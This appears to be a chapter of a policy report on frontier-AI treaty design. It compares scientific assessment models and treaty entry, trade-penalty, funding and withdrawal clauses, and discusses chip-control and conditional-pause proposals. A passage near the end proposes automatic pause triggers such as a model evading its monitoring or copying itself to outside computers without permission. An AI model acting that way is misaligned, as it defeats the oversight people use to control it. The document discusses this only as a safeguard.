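Governments have two main models for producing a shared account of the evidence, which *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) compares. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write long reports and a summary for policymakers, and representatives of the 195 member governments approve the summary line by line. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and its chair, the computer scientist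 Yoshua Bengio, decides the final text.

| | Climate panel summaries | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | They approve every line | Their representatives comment, and the chair decides |
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full cycle | Six months for the interim report |
| Main gain | Governments have accepted the findings | No government can delete a finding |
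| Main loss | Politics can weaken or delay the text | Governments can more easily ignore it |

Line-by-line approval gives every government a chance to object, including those whose conduct is under discussion. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, although the material stayed in the longer report. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach compromise. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to call the science foreign propaganda.

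Approval doesn't guarantee support, however. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference formally "welcome" the report.

The expert-led AI report can better keep up with a technology that changes every few months. Its full version came out in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment on the interim version and record their disagreement. Ireland's representative thought its tone "excessively negative", and the report could include this view without softening the text. But most of those countries were rich, Britain had set the procedure alone, and governments had not committed to its conclusions.

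Pouget and colleagues recommended both kinds of report. The UN would run a slow, broad process with close government involvement, while independent scientists would assess the most advanced systems every year under another organisation. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN might weaken the work on AI risks without gaining the political support that government approval brings. The UN has since chosen something close to that option. Governments appoint the members of its panel but don't approve the panel's findings.

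The UN's decision not to give governments line-by-line approval of the panel's text looks better now than it might have in 2024. The United States voted against the panel's members, so it would probably have used that power to delay or soften the text. The US can now ignore the panel's findings but can't edit them. The independent annual report that Pouget and colleagues wanted is still useful, because the UN panel covers far more than frontier risks.

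Neither way of writing a report guarantees access to the evidence. Scientists in many countries can measure the atmosphere, but they can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. The interim AI report used only published sources and had no way to include confidential data. Most of the missing evidence belongs to companies in the United States and China, so those two countries could still influence what the world knows about the risks even if neither had a vote on the text. An agreement could reduce this influence by requiring developers to share their safety test results confidentially with an independent panel.

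## Entry, benefits, penalties and exit

A state that accepts the evidence today may still find an agreement inconvenient in a few years. It can put off joining, press for weaker rules, obey only the rules that suit it, or leave. Older treaties contain clauses against each of these tactics, but those clauses have restrained small states much better than large ones.

### Thirty years of waiting for 44 states

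The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. Under Article XIV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), it takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect for everyone else. The drafters listed states that had taken part in that year's negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, which included Bangladesh and Peru as well as the United States and China.

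By the end of August 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 still had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Neither signed nor ratified | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

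The United States pushed for the test ban treaty and was the first to sign it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia revoked its ratification to match the American position. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry accuses Washington of helping to draft rules that it demands others obey but won't accept itself. Russia is not a neutral critic, but its description of American conduct on this treaty is fair.

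The entry rule also gives each state that has not joined an excuse to stay out. Many observers think China is waiting for the United States, and Pakistan has said it will not join before India does. India objected in 1996 to being on the list, because it had already rejected the treaty and saw the list as a way to pressure it.

The treaty has still had some effect. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and the mid-1990s, and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. More than 90% of the treaty's 337 monitoring sites are ready and already send data to the signatories. But Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, told Kommersant that inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force. The major powers' restraint is also voluntary. In October 2025, President Trump said he intended to resume American testing, and other countries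 had no way under the treaty to stop him.

An AI agreement could likewise start its monitoring before it entered into force. It would need a better entry rule.

### A number of states or a share of activity

Other treaties have used less demanding rules and started much sooner.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from signing to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | All 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
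| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals | 15 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 states | 15 months |

If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states join, no single country can delay it, but it may start without the countries that matter most, as the Mine Ban Treaty did. Requiring the members to account for a set share of the relevant activity makes the biggest participants harder to leave out.

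An entry threshold based on compute would give odd results for frontier AI, even though compute is the obvious measure of activity. If a treaty required ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's compute, the United States, with 72%, could bring it into force alone. Because China has 10%, its ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90%. But at 91%, a group of smaller states with just over 9% between them could also block the treaty.

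A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states before the treaty takes effect, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with three nuclear powers. Either of the two could then delay the treaty, but each can already make a limit on frontier training fail by refusing it. Waiting for both also protects each from having to restrain itself alone, which would leave it 2 worse off in the example of two states that create most of the risk. There is no similar reason to wait for 42 others.

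### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* gave states a reason to join and stay by requiring members to restrict trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by proving that it obeyed the protocol's limits anyway.

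Each new member made staying out more costly, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. South Korea, whose manufacturers relied on the chemicals and exported much of what they made, joined in 1992. The restrictions also reduced leakage, since a factory that moved to a non-member would lose most of its customers.

Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, help with the cost. Donors and recipients have equal power over the fund that provides this help. Each group has seven members on its executive committee, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, according to rules published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Neither group can therefore approve spending without majority support from the other.

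The fund also helped bring in large countries that had stayed out. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, Britain pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

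The protocol also made its limits hard to delay. Its original text, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), scheduled a 50% cut that would apply unless two-thirds of the voting parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. In 1990 the parties instead agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely. According to the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, a formal amendment binds only the states that ratify it, but the parties can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds every member. A government therefore can't avoid a tighter limit just by declining to ratify it.

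The Montreal Protocol dealt fairly well with a major power that broke the rules. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons. The other parties put conditions on its exports, and international donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia had stopped production by the end of 2000.

But the problem was easier to solve than that of frontier AI. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and the American government had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own use of the chemicals even if few other countries did the same. Trade limits and aid worked on states that had relatively little to lose.

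### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether trade penalties could do the same for climate change, where the sacrifice is larger. In his model, club members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on the emissions a product caused, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

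Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the club collapsed and countries cut emissions very little. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them. Modest penalties can therefore sustain cooperation when the obligations are modest, but not when they are very demanding.

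The earlier example of ten equal states shows why the entry rule matters too. Once four states have joined, a fifth gets 4 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, a difference of 2.5. Suppose each member now restricts its trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.6.

| Members already in the agreement | Trade penalty for an outsider | Gain from staying out before the penalty | Does the outsider join? |
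|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | No |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | Yes |

An agreement that starts with four members doesn't grow. One that starts with five is unstable, because a member that left would save 2.5 and lose only 2.4, as it would face just four others. With six members, a state that left would lose 3.0 to save 2.5, so all six stay and the other four join. If this penalty is available, negotiators should therefore require six ratifications before the treaty takes effect.

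The example assumes that restricting trade costs the members nothing and that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus recognised that outsiders might retaliate against the club and wanted trade law to forbid it. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against the United States, as its threats over the shipping charge suggest.

### What would work on the United States and China

Trade penalties may be too small to change American policy on frontier AI. American companies export about $2 trillion of goods a year. If every other country imposed a 10% tariff on those goods and American exporters bore all of it, they would lose about $200 billion a year. Five American technology companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Investment is only a rough guide to what a country would lose by slowing down, but it suggests that slowing frontier AI is closer to Nordhaus's $100 carbon price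 than to his $25 one.

| Incentive | United States | China | Most smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced chips | Weak, because American companies design most of them | Potentially strong, but weaker as China builds its own supply | Strong |
| Tariffs on non-members | Weak, and likely to bring retaliation | Moderate if the United States, Europe and Japan took part | Strong |
| Money or technical help | Negligible | Negligible | Strong for poorer states |
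| Access to foreign markets for AI companies | Moderate if many rich countries acted together | Moderate | Weak, since few have companies to protect |
| Matching restraint by the main rival | Strong if the government fears the danger | Strong if the government fears the danger | Does not apply |

The United States and China can each agree to slow down at the same time as the other, an incentive that nobody else can offer them. In the two-state example, this incentive keeps both in the agreement without tariffs or payments. It works only if each government thinks the danger is serious and can tell whether the other is complying. Outsiders can add to this incentive but probably can't replace it.

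If both major powers joined, they could use trade to bring in other states. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would certify whether states enforced common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Few other governments could ignore this rule if both major powers adopted it. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But the review could not show that enforcement would work on the two states most able to resist it.

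### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered most states an unequal deal. Those without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections to verify this. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed every party, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But the treaty set no deadline for disarmament, no inspections of progress and no penalty for failure.

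The states without nuclear weapons did have one source of leverage. The treaty's first term was 25 years, so in 1995 the parties had to decide whether to continue it. The states without nuclear weapons gave up that leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty permanently, and in return the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. The negotiators met that deadline, but the United States and China never ratified the ban.

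Defenders of the nuclear powers point out that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 weapons in 1986 to about 12,000. Most of that reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow, which both still have thousands of weapons. Critics object that the nuclear powers are modernising their forces and that China's arsenal is growing. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to disarm. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three without ruling on whether any state had broken a duty to disarm.

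Access to nuclear technology was supposed to reward restraint, but the leading states could make exceptions for their friends. In 2008, the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. This may have been good diplomacy, but it weakened the message that a state had to give up those weapons to get the benefits.

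### Leaving under Article X

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council. The test-ban treaty has almost the same clause, with six months' notice, and both treaties let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough.

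North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, during its dispute with the inspectors, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming it had already served the rest of its notice period. The other parties have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid.

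A leading state can use a withdrawal clause more easily than other states can. In December 2001 the United States gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. It left in June 2002 despite Russia's objections. The clause gave Russia time to prepare but did not let it block the withdrawal.

The Mine Ban Treaty is stricter in one respect, because a member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine wanted to use mines against Russia, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, but the other members had no practical way to make Ukraine comply.

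A frontier AI agreement would probably need a right to withdraw, since neither the United States nor China is likely to join without one, but the drafters could make leaving slower and less rewarding. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could close the gap in about six months, three months' notice would give the remaining members little time to respond. A year would be better, provided that the limits and inspections continued until the last day. Otherwise, a departing state could use the notice period to train a model that exceeded the limits.

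The Montreal Protocol's more ordinary exit clause lets a member leave after four years by giving one year's notice, without having to claim an emergency. No member has left. The trade restrictions, the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes all gave members a reason to stay.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield would back up his proposed International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty forbids members from exporting nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under international safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would apply the same principle to large shipments of the most advanced AI chips.

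The plan has four phases:

1. Give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the register.
2. Record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands, and audit sellers at random.
3. Require security features in new chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Withhold chips from states that do not take part.

The penalty would keep working because chips become outdated quickly. A country might stockpile uranium for decades, but a developer that couldn't buy new chips would soon fall behind. The agreement would also need only a few suppliers at first, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial steps in making advanced chips. Those countries would have a reason to cooperate, because a "compute haven" with lax rules could endanger them and undercut their developers.

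Belfield acknowledges that critics could call his agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On paper, his agreement is more equal, because the suppliers would have to meet the safeguards themselves, whereas the nuclear treaty let five states keep their weapons. Enforcement would be unequal. The suppliers could stop chip deliveries to Saudi Arabia if it broke the rules, but if the United States broke them, Taiwan would have to refuse to make chips for the American companies that designed them, even though it depends on the United States for its defence.

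Belfield's idea of "multiparty control" could reduce this inequality. Chips would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. He suggests it mainly as a way to make smuggled chips useless. But if the chips in American data centres also needed approval from, say, Japan and the Netherlands, the United States could not abandon the agreement and immediately use them for a banned run. The technology needs years of development, however, today's chips lack it, and the United States would have to agree to give other countries a veto over its own chips.

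Belfield argues that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the existing export controls do not. This would benefit China if the United States could be trusted to restore access when China complied. The exception for India gives China reason to doubt that, because it suggests that suppliers may decide such questions by friendship. The World Internet Conference contends that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the advantage of the countries that impose them. If Beijing shares this view, it may prefer to wait until China can make its own advanced chips. A published test for restoring access, applied by an outside body, would make the offer more believable.

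### A pause that depends on evidence

Governments may find it easier to promise restraint if the promise takes effect only when the danger becomes clear. In March 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty based on this principle. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

| Question | Answer in the proposed treaty |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise |
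| What checks do developers face? | Model tests by public institutes during development, and audits of security and risk management |
| What triggers a pause? | A finding by the institutes that a model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who carries out the pause? | The member governments |
| Who has to join? | At least the United States and China |

The proposal leaves the threshold's number open, so the institutes could lower it without amending the treaty as algorithms improved. They could also add other measures of risk. No model would be exempt, not even one built by an international research project.

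A state expects to lose little by signing a conditional promise to pause, but it may refuse when the time comes. Suppose the United States and China each think there is a 20% chance that the institutes will call for a pause. In the two-state example, each state loses 6 from its own restraint, before counting any benefits, so the expected loss from signing is only 1.2. If the institutes do call for a pause, each state faces the full loss of 6. If both pause, each still gains 2 overall, because it values each state's restraint at 4. But a government that doubts the finding might value each state's restraint at only 2. It would then expect to lose 2 even if both paused, so it would refuse.

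The pause therefore depends on whether both governments trust the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that security rules may let an institute thoroughly test only models from its own country. The United States, a leading state, would then be checking its own models, and other governments would have to accept the results. A joint panel of institutes could review the evidence if the home government let the panel see it.

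The standard of proof is also unclear. Under the proposal, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the proposal also requires a pause when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. If tests are inconclusive, the first rule would block the model and the second would allow it, so a worried neighbouring state would prefer the first and a developer under commercial pressure the second. Tests could often be inconclusive, since the UK AI Security Institute has said that current ones can't certify a system as safe.

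Scholefield and colleagues suggest that developers could have to present a safety case, a structured argument that risks are below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a new reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of the reactor's parts, but nobody has an equally reliable way to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system. For now, a treaty could name observable triggers, such as a model evading its monitoring or copying itself to outside computers without permission. The pause would begin automatically and end only when a majority of institutes, including some from outside the developer's country, agreed that the problem was fixed. A government that wanted to continue would then have to persuade other countries, not just dispute the evidence.

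### How the clauses have performed

| Self-serving conduct | Clause that addresses it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in joining | Entry after a few named states and a number of others ratify | The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months, though France and China stayed out until 1992. The test ban, which needs 44 named states, is still waiting |
| Delay in accepting limits | Scheduled cuts that apply unless a large majority stops them | The Montreal Protocol's members replaced the planned cut with a complete phase-out |
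| Weakening rules | Separate majorities for groups with different interests | Donors and recipients share control of the Montreal fund, and neither group can take it over |
| Selective compliance | Trade limits combined with help | Russia missed its Montreal deadline but stopped production by the end of 2000 |
| Selective compliance | A duty to negotiate, without a deadline or penalty | Stockpiles fell, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and no court has decided whether any of them broke the duty |
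| Withdrawal | Notice and a statement of reasons | North Korea left and tested a bomb. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving full notice |
| Withdrawal | Loss of trade and other benefits | No state has left the Montreal Protocol, but no clause of this kind has held a major power to a sacrifice as large as a limit on frontier AI |
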